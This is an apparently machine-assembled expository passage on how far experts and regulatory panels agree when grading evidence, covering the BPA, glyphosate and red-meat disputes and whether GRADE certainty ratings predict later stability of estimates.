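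### Measuring agreement on a probability

Suppose that three assessors judge whether mean exposure to a chemical exceeds some limit. Their ranges for the probability are:

| Assessor | Range | Midpoint | Odds at midpoint | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50–75% | 62.5% | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| B | 66–90% | 78% | 3.5 | 1.27 |
| C | 90–95% | 92.5% | 12.3 | 2.51 |

No probability satisfies all three, because it would have to be at least 90% for C and at most 75% for A. Yet if the group settled on 66–90% after discussion, its report would look the same as one from a group whose members had all chosen that range at the start.

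Kappa is a poor way to describe this disagreement because it needs fixed categories that don't overlap, and EFSA's assessors may give any probability range. Even if they all kept to the standard ranges, two assessors who put the probability at 89% and 91% would fall into different categories despite agreeing almost perfectly.

An alternative is to measure how much the ranges overlap. A and B share the 9 points from 66% to 75%, out of the 40 they cover together. B and C meet only at 90%, and A and C do not overlap. This measure is easy to understand, but it favors vague answers. An assessor who answers 0–100% to every question will overlap with everybody, so a study should also report the width of the ranges.

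Another method is to compare single values, such as the midpoints, on a log-odds scale. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. This scale gives more weight to differences near certainty. Moving from 50% to 55% raises the odds only from 1 to about 1.2, while moving from 94% to 99% raises them from about 16 to 99. That seems right for hazards, where a 6% chance of being wrong may call for quite different precautions from a 1% chance.

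The standard deviation of the three log-odds is 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers have to decide in advance how to treat an assessor who claims to be completely certain.

They can also measure each assessor's distance from the pooled view. The mean log-odds is 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. C's odds are about three times the pooled odds, which are about two and a half times A's. In a group this small, each person's own answer noticeably shifts the mean toward it. When C is left out of the pool, C's odds are about five times the pooled odds of A and B.

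The result also depends on how the group pools its answers. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits separately gives 69–87%, which is narrower than A's or B's range and does not overlap C's. Taking the envelope, from the lowest limit to the highest, gives 50–95%. A decision-maker who saw only the averaged range would not know that one of the three experts rejected every value in it.

These measures show how far assessors differ on one question, and none of them is a reliability coefficient. If the assessors judged many questions, researchers could calculate an intraclass correlation from the log-odds, though its value would also depend on how varied the questions were.

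### Sixteen experts on bisphenol A

*Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA's 2023 opinion on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, is unusual because it includes its experts' individual answers. The experts judged, among other things, how probable it was that BPA has harmful effects below 8.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. EFSA was using this dose as the reference point for its safe intake, so a high probability would suggest that the reference point was not cautious enough.

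The experts first assessed 21 clusters of possible effects. For each cluster, they gave a range for the probability that at least one of the effects occurs in animals and is relevant and harmful to people. They then gave a probability distribution for the lowest dose at which such an effect would reach a chosen size. Most clusters had two to four experts, but 16 judged the two clusters with the most influence on the result, cellular immunity and allergic lung inflammation. The experts discussed their first answers in facilitated meetings and could then change them.

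After all this, their estimates of the lowest harmful dose in those two clusters still ranged over several orders of magnitude. They often drew opposite conclusions from the same material. Some thought a limited change in the number of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, might not affect immune function, and others thought it might. One of them found a study of allergic reactions "very convincing", while the reasons given for doubting it included the lack of a dose-response relationship and possible litter effects (pups from one litter resemble each other, so they are not independent observations).

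Part of the disagreement resembles the trouble GRADE raters have with thresholds. The group had agreed to count a change in an antibody linked to allergic asthma only if it reached 40%. Two experts accepted this figure but said they would have chosen 20% and 30%.

The published results differ greatly depending on how the working group combined the answers:

| Probability of harmful effects below the reference dose | Averaged over experts | Envelope |
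|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the 21 clusters | 56–72% | 5–100% |
| Experts' final personal judgments | 57–73% | 44–98% |

The first envelope exaggerates the disagreement. The working group calculated it by combining the lowest answers for every cluster, then the highest. Small differences add up when the question is whether at least one of many effects is real. Suppose that experts' probabilities for each of five independent clusters range from 10% to 50%. The lowest answers combine to a 41% chance of at least one effect (1 − 0.9⁵) and the highest to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), even if no expert gave the lowest or the highest answer every time. In the BPA opinion, most experts did not even judge most of the clusters.

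The second envelope is better evidence. Each of the 16 experts received a range calculated from their own answers on the two main clusters and adjusted it for whatever the calculation had left out. But this envelope may understate the disagreement, because every calculation used the same averaged answers for the other 19 clusters.

The lowest and highest values the experts allowed were 44% and 98%. In odds, these are about 0.8 and 49, which differ by a factor of about 60. Some of this spread is each expert's own uncertainty, but judging roughly from the published averages, much of it came from differences between experts. The mean lower limit was 57% and the mean upper limit was 73%, so an individual's range was 16 points wide on average, compared with 54 points from the lowest value to the highest.

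The working group published the envelope beside the averaged range of 57–73% and noted the wide range of opinion. Reporting only the averaged range would have been misleading, because its narrowness does not mean that the experts agreed. The group used the averaged result when it considered whether to add a further safety factor, which is defensible because a decision requires some way of combining the answers.

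BPA may also be an unusually hard case. The evidence came from animal studies with disputed methods, the experts found the judgments difficult, and only four of the 16 were specialists in immunotoxicology. The opinion shows that experts can read the same studies, hear each other's reasons and still give very different probabilities, but one opinion cannot show how closely EFSA's experts agree in general.

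### Rating the same toxicity studies

Before judging a chemical, assessors must decide which studies to rely on. Many regulators use the Klimisch method, which sorts studies into "reliable without restrictions", "reliable with restrictions", "not reliable" and "not assignable" (too little information to decide). Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, compared the Klimisch method with CRED, their more detailed method for studies of harm to aquatic life. They used a ring test, in which many people independently assess the same material.

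The 75 participants came from regulators, consultancies and industry in 12 countries. They first rated two of eight studies each with the Klimisch method and, a few months later, two different ones with a draft of CRED, though some took part in only one phase. Between 9 and 20 people rated each study with each method. The organisers expected most of the eight studies to fall on the border between "reliable with restrictions" and "not reliable", a distinction that often decides whether a regulator uses a study.

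Kase and colleagues devised their own measure of consistency. They took the share of ratings in the most common category and subtracted the average share of the other two, excluding ratings of "not assignable". The measure is 100% if everyone agrees and zero if the ratings are spread evenly. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance. Average consistency was 45% with Klimisch and 56% with CRED. Consistency was higher with CRED for five studies and lower for three, and they call the improvement "only a trend".

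Leaving out "not assignable" makes a considerable difference, because its share of all ratings rose from 6% with Klimisch to 20% with CRED. The paper gives full counts for three of the studies, which tested an insecticide on algae, a hormone on zebrafish and an industrial chemical on trout eggs. The counts are enough to calculate how often two randomly chosen raters would agree.

| | Insecticide: Klimisch, CRED | Hormone: Klimisch, CRED | Industrial chemical: Klimisch, CRED |
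|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, as Kase and colleagues measured it | 47%, 79% | 33%, 45% | 33%, 25% |
| Two raters choose the same of four categories | 51%, 40% | 44%, 44% | 48%, 27% |
| Two raters agree on whether the study is reliable enough to use | 51%, 80% | 100%, 51% | 48%, 53% |

(In the first row, the changes for the hormone and industrial-chemical studies match the smallest rise and smallest fall that Kase and colleagues report, which they would not do if "not assignable" counted.)

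For the insecticide study, CRED looks much better on the published measure but worse on agreement over all four categories. Its users mostly agreed that the study was not usable, but disagreed about whether it was bad or just badly reported. That distinction matters to someone who could ask the laboratory for more information, but may not matter to a regulator who has to decide today. Kase and colleagues described these three studies in detail because the two methods gave significantly different results, so they are not a random sample. Still, the ring test gives only weak support for the claim that a longer list of criteria makes assessors agree.

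It better supports the claim that such a list helps assessors notice problems. In the insecticide study, the test concentrations exceeded the amount that can dissolve in water. Only one of the 17 Klimisch users mentioned this, and that person still rated the study "reliable with restrictions". Nearly all of the six CRED users who rated the study unreliable gave the excess concentrations as a reason.

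The hormone study shows why more agreement is not always an improvement. All nine Klimisch users found it reliable enough to use, four without restrictions and five with them. (The article originally gave the second number as 11, which Kase and colleagues corrected in an erratum.) The study was an industry report produced under Good Laboratory Practice, a quality-assurance standard, and Klimisch users may give studies that follow this standard a high rating by default. The Klimisch users rated a journal article based on the same data as less reliable. CRED users found flaws in the report, including missing control data, and 12 of 19 called it unreliable. The agreement among Klimisch users may have come partly from trust in the report's format.

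CRED users still needed judgment to turn the criteria into a reliability category, much as Berkman's reviewers did when they combined domain scores. One person called a study unreliable although it met 90% of the criteria, and another called a study reliable with restrictions although it met only 47%. Even so, the share of participants who were confident or very confident in their reliability ratings rose from 60% with Klimisch to 80% with CRED, a larger and statistically clearer gain than the gain in consistency.

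### What structured elicitation improves

Some food-safety projects go further than EFSA's usual discussion and test the experts. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this when estimating what share of various diseases comes from food rather than water, animals or other people. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* covers 18 infectious diseases and lead poisoning in 14 regions. For each quantity, experts gave a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, meaning they thought there was a 90% chance that the true value lay between those two percentiles.

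The experts also answered "seed" questions, whose answers they didn't know but the analysts already had or would get later. With 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th percentile. An expert whose results are close to this pattern is well calibrated. If ten of the 20 values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the expert is overconfident. The method, called Cooke's Classical Model, also scores how informative the answers are, because an expert could include nearly all the true values by giving enormous ranges. Analysts can then give more weight to the experts who scored well on both.

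*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that the WHO task force chose this method partly because it limits the effect of individual biases and because numerous studies in other fields had validated it. Those reasons concern accuracy rather than agreement. Calibration compares an expert's judgments with the truth, so experts can agree closely and still be badly calibrated. For example, two experts may give nearly identical narrow ranges that miss half the true values. A third expert with different, wider ranges may be much better calibrated, in which case the weighting would move the group's answer away from the majority.

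Weighting changes how much each expert's answer counts, but it doesn't make the experts agree. In the exposure example, if C had done far better than A and B on the seed questions, the pooled answer might be close to 90–95%, but A's own answer would still be 50–75%. The pooled result also doesn't show how far the experts differed. If one expert is sure that food causes 10–20% of a disease and another is sure that it causes 70–80%, their pooled distribution will cover roughly the same range as if both had answered 10–80%, even though the first pair of answers shows complete disagreement and the second shows shared uncertainty.

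Structured elicitation can reduce one kind of disagreement by making sure everyone answers the same question. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, gives the example of a salad contaminated by a knife that had just cut raw chicken. Some experts might blame the salad and others the chicken, even if they agreed about every fact. The study's experts had to attribute the illness to whichever food brought the germs into the kitchen, here the chicken.

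It is harder to say whether discussion reduces the remaining disagreement. At the last stage of the BPA assessment, only two of the 16 experts changed their answers after seeing everyone's final probabilities. They may have had little left to learn because they had already discussed the main clusters at length. EFSA could show how much those earlier discussions changed the experts' answers by publishing the first and final answers it already collects, for BPA and for its other opinions.

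## What happens when whole panels read the same evidence differently?

The volunteers in a reliability study have little at stake, because no chemical is banned on the basis of their ratings. Regulators and guideline panels put their names to their ratings, follow their own rules that they have used for years, and often know before they start that somebody will object. They have disagreed publicly over bisphenol A (BPA), the weedkiller glyphosate, and red meat. These cases are well known because the panels disagreed, so they can show how panels diverge but not how often.

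Panels that reach different conclusions may disagree about the evidence, or they may be answering different questions. If their answers would still differ when both were given the same precisely worded question, they disagree about the evidence. In the hip-fracture example, the raters disagreed about the evidence when they judged bias, but they were answering different questions when they judged imprecision. More studies can settle disagreements about the evidence, but not about which question to ask.

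### Bisphenol A: two limits a thousandfold apart

EFSA's 16 BPA experts gave widely differing probabilities, but their panel still had to set a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. It cut this limit from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. The calculation in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* has four steps:

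1. Mouse pups whose mothers had received BPA had a higher percentage of Th17 immune cells. The panel estimated the dose that raises this percentage by 40% and took the lower confidence limit.
2. It multiplied that dose by 0.0155 to convert it from mice to people, which gave 8.2 nanograms.
3. It divided by 2.5 because people may be more sensitive than mice, and by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.
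4. It divided by a further 2 because its experts had, on average, put the probability of harmful effects below 8.2 nanograms at 57–73%. The panel chose 2 so that the lowest harmful dose would be about as likely to lie above the adjusted figure as below it. The result, 8.2 / 50 = 0.16, rounds to 0.2.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected this limit and calculated its own. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has an interest because BPA can leach into medicines from packaging and equipment, also disagreed with replacing the old limit with this one. Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT, 2026) compared the assessments and agreed with the BfR.

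| Assessment | Daily limit per kilogram of body weight | Effect it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 nanograms | Kidney weight in mice |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | Th17 cells in mice |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 nanograms | Sperm count in rats |
| COT, 2026 | 200 nanograms | Sperm count in rats |

The BfR's limit is 20 times lower than EFSA's old one, so the two bodies agreed that the old limit was too high. But the remaining gap can determine whether people's intake is judged too high. EFSA estimated, from old exposure data, that people take in a hundred to a thousand times its new limit. An intake a hundred times EFSA's new limit is only a tenth of the BfR's.

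Most of the gap comes from the choice of effect. COT reports that EFSA started from a dose of 0.53 micrograms per kilogram in mice, while the BfR started from 26 in one rat study and 50 in another. EFSA's opinion also gives a conversion factor for rats, 0.1656. Applied to the BfR's 26 micrograms, it gives a human dose of 4.3 micrograms, about 525 times EFSA's 8.2 nanograms. Dividing by EFSA's own factor of 50 would then give a limit of 86 nanograms, less than half the BfR's but hundreds of times EFSA's. (The BfR did not calculate its limit this way. It combined ranges for the conversion factor and other uncertainties, and arrived at a dose that it considers protective of 99% of the population with 95% confidence.)

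#### Does a change in immune cells count as harm?

EFSA and EMA agreed on several points, according to their joint report (EMA, 2023). Neither disputed the increase in Th17 cells in mice, and both accepted that there was no direct causal link between these cells and the type of allergy under discussion. Both were also willing, in principle, to base a limit on an intermediate endpoint (a change in the body that may lead to disease) instead of an apical endpoint (the disease or loss of function itself).

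EMA and EFSA disagreed about how much proof is needed to link the change to the disease. EMA wanted direct evidence, from within the studies, that the change lies on the causal path to the disease. EFSA was willing to establish the link from separate lines of evidence, and its experts had judged how probable the link was.

EFSA's strongest argument concerns effects that standard tests leave out. CLARITY-BPA, a large US research programme, found no immune toxicity at low doses in rats, but it did not measure Th17 cells in mice. EFSA's low limit also did not depend only on those cells. Effects on ovarian follicles, sperm motility and uric acid appeared at doses no more than about seven times higher, so ignoring the Th17 result would have closed little of the thousandfold gap. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), an article defending EFSA, points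 out that EFSA followed a protocol fixed in advance and included academic studies as well as those that follow official test guidelines.

The BfR argues that nobody has shown the change makes animals or people ill, and that the key experiment was weak. The healthy mice with more Th17 cells showed no inflammation. They lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and ate feed that nobody had tested for it, so they probably took in more than the recorded dose. EFSA's mouse-to-human factor came from measurements on one or two animals over one hour, although two other studies had followed enough animals for 24 hours. The BfR thinks this factor alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. Correcting it would raise EFSA's limit to between 2 and 20 nanograms, still far below 200.

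The two sides also drew different conclusions from drug trials. The BfR says that drugs that counteract Th17 cells have failed in various diseases associated with those cells. When EMA raised a similar objection, EFSA cited the success of such drugs in treating chronic inflammation of the body's linings, but accepted that the results for internal organs were less clear. Both may be right about the trials they have in mind, but neither result shows that BPA makes people ill.

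They also included different studies. With some exceptions, EFSA considered only research published from 2013 to October 2018. A fixed date range makes it harder for assessors to pick the studies they like, but this one ended more than four years before the opinion came out. The BfR and COT both objected that it excluded relevant work. EFSA said that newer studies had confirmed the effect on Th17 cells. That would answer the objection for the mouse result but not for the conversion factor.

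#### Evidence or question?

The joint report attributes the deadlock partly to the agencies' different purposes. EMA assesses medicines, for which companies submit studies that follow set guidelines. COT adds that EMA weighs a medicine's risk against its benefit to patients. EFSA has to set an intake that protects the general population over a lifetime. It makes sense that the two agencies want different kinds of proof.

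However, the BfR set the same type of limit as EFSA, but a thousand times higher. Different purposes therefore cannot explain most of that gap. The two agencies disagreed about the evidence, including which studies were reliable and what a change in mouse cells means for people.

The critics also disagreed with each other. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed four studies of BPA and sperm, all of which the BfR had also discussed. The FDA gave more weight to the two that found no effect, while the BfR based its limit on the two that did. COT considered the FDA's review scientifically robust but still preferred the BfR's conclusion.

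### The duty to publish a disagreement

Article 30 of the EU's food-law regulation requires EFSA to watch for possible conflicts between its opinions and those of bodies doing similar work. If a serious conflict arises with a national body or another EU agency, the two must try to resolve it. If they can't, they must publish a joint document that explains the disputed science and the uncertainties in the data.

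EFSA's *Advisory Forum Recommended Good Practice* describes how this should work with national bodies. The two sides share any missing data, and their experts hold a jointly chaired meeting. They then publish an agreed document, which may simply be detailed minutes, alongside the final opinions.

European Union law also covers disagreement within EFSA. The agency's panels decide by majority, but they must record minority opinions, and EFSA must publish them. An expert who has doubts but eventually accepts the consensus leaves no minority opinion to publish.

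In the BPA case, EMA submitted comments during a public consultation that ended in February 2022 and met EFSA that November. EFSA published its opinion and its joint reports with EMA and the BfR on 19 April 2023, according to Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA dietary exposure to BPA is unsafe*. EMA still rejected the new limit, and the two agencies wrote in their joint report that convergence was impossible.

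The joint report made the disagreement much easier to understand. Without it, a reader would have known only that one agency considered BPA in food a health concern and another disputed the reasoning. The report shows that they accepted the same finding in mice but disagreed about what it proves. However, it does not estimate how much each point of disagreement affects the limit, so a decision-maker could not tell from it which points matter most.

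Despite the dispute, the EU adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food in December 2024. The ban took effect in January 2025 with an 18-month phase-out.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) has since strengthened Article 30. It requires joint reports to give the reasons for a divergence, including differences in method. The EFSA–EMA report had already done this, so the new wording mostly makes existing good practice mandatory. The regulation also lets the European Commission turn to the European Chemicals Agency when EFSA and another EU body disagree about how to classify a substance's hazards. This option would not have settled the BPA dispute, which was about a safe dose.

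The legislators' stated reason was that conflicting opinions had created uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. They want agencies to avoid such conflicts, partly by developing methods together. Shared methods would remove some needless disagreement, but they could also hide a real scientific dispute, because experts may disagree about the method itself.

Medical Xpress (2023) called the EFSA–EMA clash a rare public rift between two EU agencies. EFSA promises in its good-practice document to list every matter that has gone through the procedure with a national body. Dividing the number of matters on that list by the number of EFSA opinions would give a rough rate of open conflict, though it would miss any case where no other body checked EFSA's work.

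### Glyphosate: different studies and different tests

In March 2015, a working group of the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

The common explanation that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk accounts for only some of the disagreement over glyphosate. A hazard assessment considers whether something can cause cancer at all, while a risk assessment estimates how likely it is to do so at the doses people actually encounter. In 2016, a meeting of United Nations experts on pesticide residues found glyphosate unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet. That finding and IARC's could both be true, because one is about risk and the other is about hazard. But the distinction does not explain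 why IARC and EFSA disagreed, since EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard.

IARC considered studies of both glyphosate and commercial weedkillers that combine it with other ingredients. EFSA assessed only glyphosate, the active substance, because EU countries authorise the finished products separately. If another ingredient damages DNA, IARC could be right about the products and EFSA right about glyphosate.

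They also accepted different studies as evidence. IARC relies on publicly available evidence, which lets outside scientists check its reasoning. EFSA also used unpublished company reports, including long-term animal experiments that IARC could not examine in full. IARC's rule guards against hidden data, but ignoring large experiments because a company owns the reports might distort the picture.

Even when both bodies considered the same mouse experiments, they interpreted the results differently. IARC gave weight to trend tests, which ask whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. EFSA put more emphasis on pairwise tests, which compare each treated group with the untreated one. The choice of test can change whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose four groups of 50 mice receive zero, low, medium and high doses of glyphosate, in equal steps, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 mice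 respectively develop a rare tumour. Comparing the high-dose group with the untreated group gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not statistically significant. A standard trend test on all four groups gives a significant p-value of about 0.025.

Christopher Portier, an invited specialist at IARC's meeting, and more than 90 other scientists argued publicly that EFSA was wrong to discount the trends. A trend test uses all the groups and is better at detecting a small effect that grows with dose. EFSA argued that the increases appeared at very high doses, were inconsistent between experiments and fell within the range seen in untreated mice in earlier studies. Experimenters also test for many kinds of tumour, so some trends will look significant by chance. Both arguments are reasonable, and a panel could accept the trend test without believing that every significant trend is real.

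The animal evidence mattered so much because of how IARC combines its ratings. Its working group called the human evidence, mainly studies linking glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, "limited". EFSA called it "very limited". Under IARC's rules, limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence normally lead to "probably carcinogenic". If the group had rated the animal evidence as limited too, the usual result would have been "possibly carcinogenic", so a modest disagreement about a few tumours in mice could change the classification.

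Later European reviews reached similar conclusions to EFSA's. In 2017 and again in 2022, the European Chemicals Agency decided not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. EFSA identified no critical areas of concern in 2023, and the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. These reviews used the same EU criteria and many of the same company studies as the 2015 assessment, so they are not independent of it.

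### Red meat: the same grade, different advice

*Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption* (2019), by Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, applied GRADE to the question of how much of these meats adults should eat, which most dietary guidelines had already answered. The panel, part of an international group called NutriRECS, suggested that adults continue eating their current amounts of red and processed meat. It labelled both recommendations weak and the certainty of the evidence low.

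The panel drew on four systematic reviews of health effects and one of people's values and preferences. The Hospitalist's *It may be time to reconsider how we communicate nutrition information* reports that eating less unprocessed red meat might slightly reduce major cardiovascular outcomes and type 2 diabetes. This result came from 23 cohort studies, which follow people who choose their own diets, and its certainty was low to very low.

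Prominent nutrition epidemiologists, including Walter Willett and Frank Hu at Harvard, rejected the grading, arguing that GRADE suits drugs better than diets. Researchers can't randomly assign thousands of people to eat steak or beans for 30 years, so most of the evidence on meat and disease has to come from cohort studies, which usually start with a rating of low certainty under GRADE. The critics preferred to judge those studies together with shorter trials that measure effects such as changes in cholesterol. They also objected to the trial evidence, most of which came from a large American trial of a low-fat diet. Women in the low-fat group ate only somewhat less red meat than the others, so the trial was a poor test of whether meat is harmful.

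GRADE's defenders have good reason to give cohort studies a low grade even when a better study is impractical. People who eat a lot of meat may also smoke more or exercise less, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of these differences. But a low grade does not show that meat is harmless. The critics could accept that the evidence is uncertain and still think it strong enough to act on.

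This part of the dispute is about how far to trust consistent results from cohort studies. The sides also had different questions in mind. NutriRECS advised individuals, whereas many of its critics were thinking about public health. EBSCO's *Holy Cow! Reheating the debate on eating red meat* reports, with low certainty, that eating less red meat is associated with 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people. One person may reasonably decide that a possible benefit of that size isn't worth giving up a favourite food. If the effect is real, though, it would mean 70,000 fewer deaths among 10 million people, which a health ministry could hardly ignore.

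The panel's view of what people want also influenced its advice. Its review found that meat eaters are attached to meat and mostly unwilling to eat less of it, though that evidence was also of low certainty. The panel deliberately left out environmental effects and animal welfare. Someone who thinks dietary advice should cover these could agree with every GRADE rating and still reject the recommendation.

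Consultant360's *New guidelines challenge current red meat recommendations* reports that the panel was also divided, passing both recommendations by 11 votes to 3. The three dissenters had the same reviews and the same low certainty rating, but preferred a weak recommendation to eat less.

NutriRECS and EFSA's BPA panel treated uncertainty in almost opposite ways. EFSA's experts were unsure whether harm occurred below their reference dose, so the panel halved the limit. NutriRECS was unsure whether meat caused harm, so it advised people not to change how much they ate. Neither choice follows from the certainty of the evidence alone, but both are defensible because people choose to eat meat and enjoy it, while hardly anyone chooses to swallow a chemical from packaging.

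## Does agreement show that the ratings are right?

A high kappa shows that raters gave the same answers. People who rely on a guideline also need the answers to be right, which is a matter of validity. Reliability and validity are connected in the following way:

1. If two raters give the same evidence different grades, at least one of them is wrong. Raters who often disagree therefore can't all be right.
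2. If two raters give the same grade, they may both be right or both be wrong.
3. So low reliability limits how valid the ratings can be, but high reliability doesn't guarantee any validity.

The limit in the third step can be calculated. Pairs of Berkman's reviewers chose the same overall grade about 39% of the time. At best, both were right whenever they agreed and one was right whenever they disagreed, so the average reviewer was right at most about 70% of the time (39% + 61% / 2). Agreement doesn't set a minimum, because reviewers who all answered "low" every time would have agreed perfectly however many of their answers were wrong.

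The first step assumes that there is one right grade. This contradicts EFSA's theory of uncertainty, at least for panels that know different things. The assumption is fair for GRADE raters who have the same studies and the same threshold, but a single grade is still hard to prove wrong. An estimate with a low grade may turn out to be accurate, just as it may rain after a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. Researchers therefore have to check across many grades whether estimates with higher grades are accurate more often.

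### A more reliable tool, or a more lenient one?

The trial of CHIMERAS, the rival to GRADE, shows why agreement can't settle the matter. CHIMERAS had the higher ICC, but the two groups of raters graded the same 100 Cochrane reviews very differently. The middle row is what remains after the percentages that Wu and colleagues published:

| | GRADE | CHIMERAS |
|---|---|---|
| High (or, with CHIMERAS, very high) | 11% | 54% |
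| In between | 12% | 36% |
| Low or very low | 77% | 10% |

At least 67 of the reviews must have been rated low or very low with GRADE but not with CHIMERAS. The ICC can't show which grades were right, because it compares raters who used the same tool. If every CHIMERAS rater had raised every grade by one level, the ICC would have been the same. CHIMERAS may be uniformly lenient, or GRADE may be too strict. The labels may also differ in meaning, since GRADE has no "very high" category.

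The GRADE raters in the trial were not unusually harsh. Starck and Boutron (2025), in *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years*, collected 59,979 grades from 6,346 reviews. They used a language model to extract the grades and were still checking the extraction. In their preliminary results, 7% of the grades were high, 24% moderate, 37% low and 33% very low. But Cochrane's reviewers all follow the same guidance, so tens of thousands of their grades could be too strict in the same way.

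GRADE and CINeMA can also give different ratings for the same network meta-analysis. Noori, Sadeghirad and colleagues (2024), in *The GRADE Working Group and CINeMA approaches provided inconsistent certainty of evidence*, found this for opioids for chronic pain. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, concordance between the two methods was 1 for seizure response but only 0.42 for ischaemic stroke, even though GRADE's users had agreed with each other least on seizure response and most on stroke. Good agreement among GRADE's users therefore did not mean that another method would produce the same grades, although the low concordance on stroke may partly reflect noise among CINeMA's users, who hardly agreed with each other on that outcome.

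### Do higher grades hold up better?

Since nobody knows the true effect of a treatment, researchers test grades against later evidence. If a high grade means an estimate is close to the truth, new trials should rarely change the estimate much.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested AHRQ's variant of GRADE in this way. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded as high, each with more than eight randomised trials, and reconstructed what was known at earlier stages, such as after the first four or six trials, to get 160 partial bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these after a calibration exercise, without seeing the final results. Two reviewers graded each one independently and settled differences by consensus or with a senior researcher's help.

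The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and had the same statistical significance. They used three thresholds for "similar" and ignored changes in significance when both p-values were between 0.04 and 0.06.

They compared the results with a survey of 244 people who produced or used systematic reviews, reported in *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods* (Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues, 2015). Participants had said how likely an estimate with each grade was to remain stable as new studies appeared. On average, they expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to remain stable, 61% of moderate ones and 34% of low ones, which left 0 to 33% for the bottom grade.

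Estimates with the bottom grade, "insufficient", did much better than this, with 54% stable even on the strictest definition (95% confidence interval 33% to 74%). High-graded estimates did worse than expected, with 71% to 76% stable depending on the definition, but the shortfall could easily be chance. Only 17 bodies of evidence received a high grade, and 12 or 13 of them were stable when the survey implied about 15. Moderate-graded estimates matched expectations on all three definitions.

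Gartlehner and colleagues calculated a C index to measure how well the grades separated stable from unstable estimates. This is the probability that a randomly chosen stable estimate had a higher grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

Disagreement between raters explains only a small part of why the grades predicted so little. The raters agreed moderately well, with a single-rater ICC of 0.56, one of the better figures for a test of this kind. By a rough calculation, the same grades would have scored only about 0.6 even if they had been perfectly reliable.

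The researchers concluded that many of the low and insufficient grades were too strict. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* discloses that two of them belonged to the GRADE Working Group and three had helped write AHRQ's grading guidance. They therefore had no obvious motive to make the system look bad.

But the design probably makes low-graded evidence look more stable than it generally is, perhaps by a good deal, because only questions that ended with a high grade could enter the study. A question was less likely to qualify if later trials contradicted promising early ones, or if nobody ran later trials.

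### What happens when Cochrane updates its reviews

Studies of updated reviews avoid that problem because they don't require the evidence to end with a high grade. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared the grades in 207 Cochrane reviews with those in their updates. Grades moved from low or very low to moderate or high about twice as often as the reverse (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 4.12). No high or moderate grade fell to very low.

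This is weak evidence of validity, because the updated grade is just another GRADE rating. The team also compared the treatment effects before and after each update and found that they hardly changed on average, whether the grade had gone up or down (a ratio of 1.02 in both cases). Djulbegovic and colleagues see this as a challenge to GRADE, because they had expected it to separate biased estimates from accurate ones. Their argument seems too strong, because a low grade means that an estimate may be too high or too low, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

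*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) provides a better test because it groups reviews by their original grade and measures change in either direction. It covers 150 reviews of randomised trials whose updates added new data. An effect counted as "stable" if it kept its direction and level of statistical significance.

| Original grade | Reviews | Stable after the update |
|---|---|---|
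| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-graded estimates also changed less, typically by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the other grades. So a high grade does seem to indicate a more stable estimate. The three lower grades are hard to tell apart, and the differences between their percentages could easily be due to chance.

These counts give a C index of about 0.60, close to what Gartlehner's team found with a different design and definition of stability. A scale with only two grades, "high" and "not high", would have scored 0.59. So most of the disputes between raters described earlier, such as whether evidence is moderate or low, are over distinctions that did little to predict what happened to these estimates.

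### Stable estimates can still be wrong

Stability is an imperfect measure of whether a result is true, partly because new trials tend to change large bodies of evidence very little. If a meta-analysis already has 10,000 patients, a new trial of 300 will barely change the result, even if all the earlier trials were biased. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes*, a study of Cochrane's pregnancy and childbirth reviews, found the most change where new trials and participants made up the largest share of the evidence. High-graded evidence usually includes many patients, so it has an advantage in these tests whether or not it is biased.

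Many updates also add too little evidence to test the earlier conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a changed conclusion in only 8 of 204 updated reviews, but 111 of the 204 had no new trials in the main meta-analysis.

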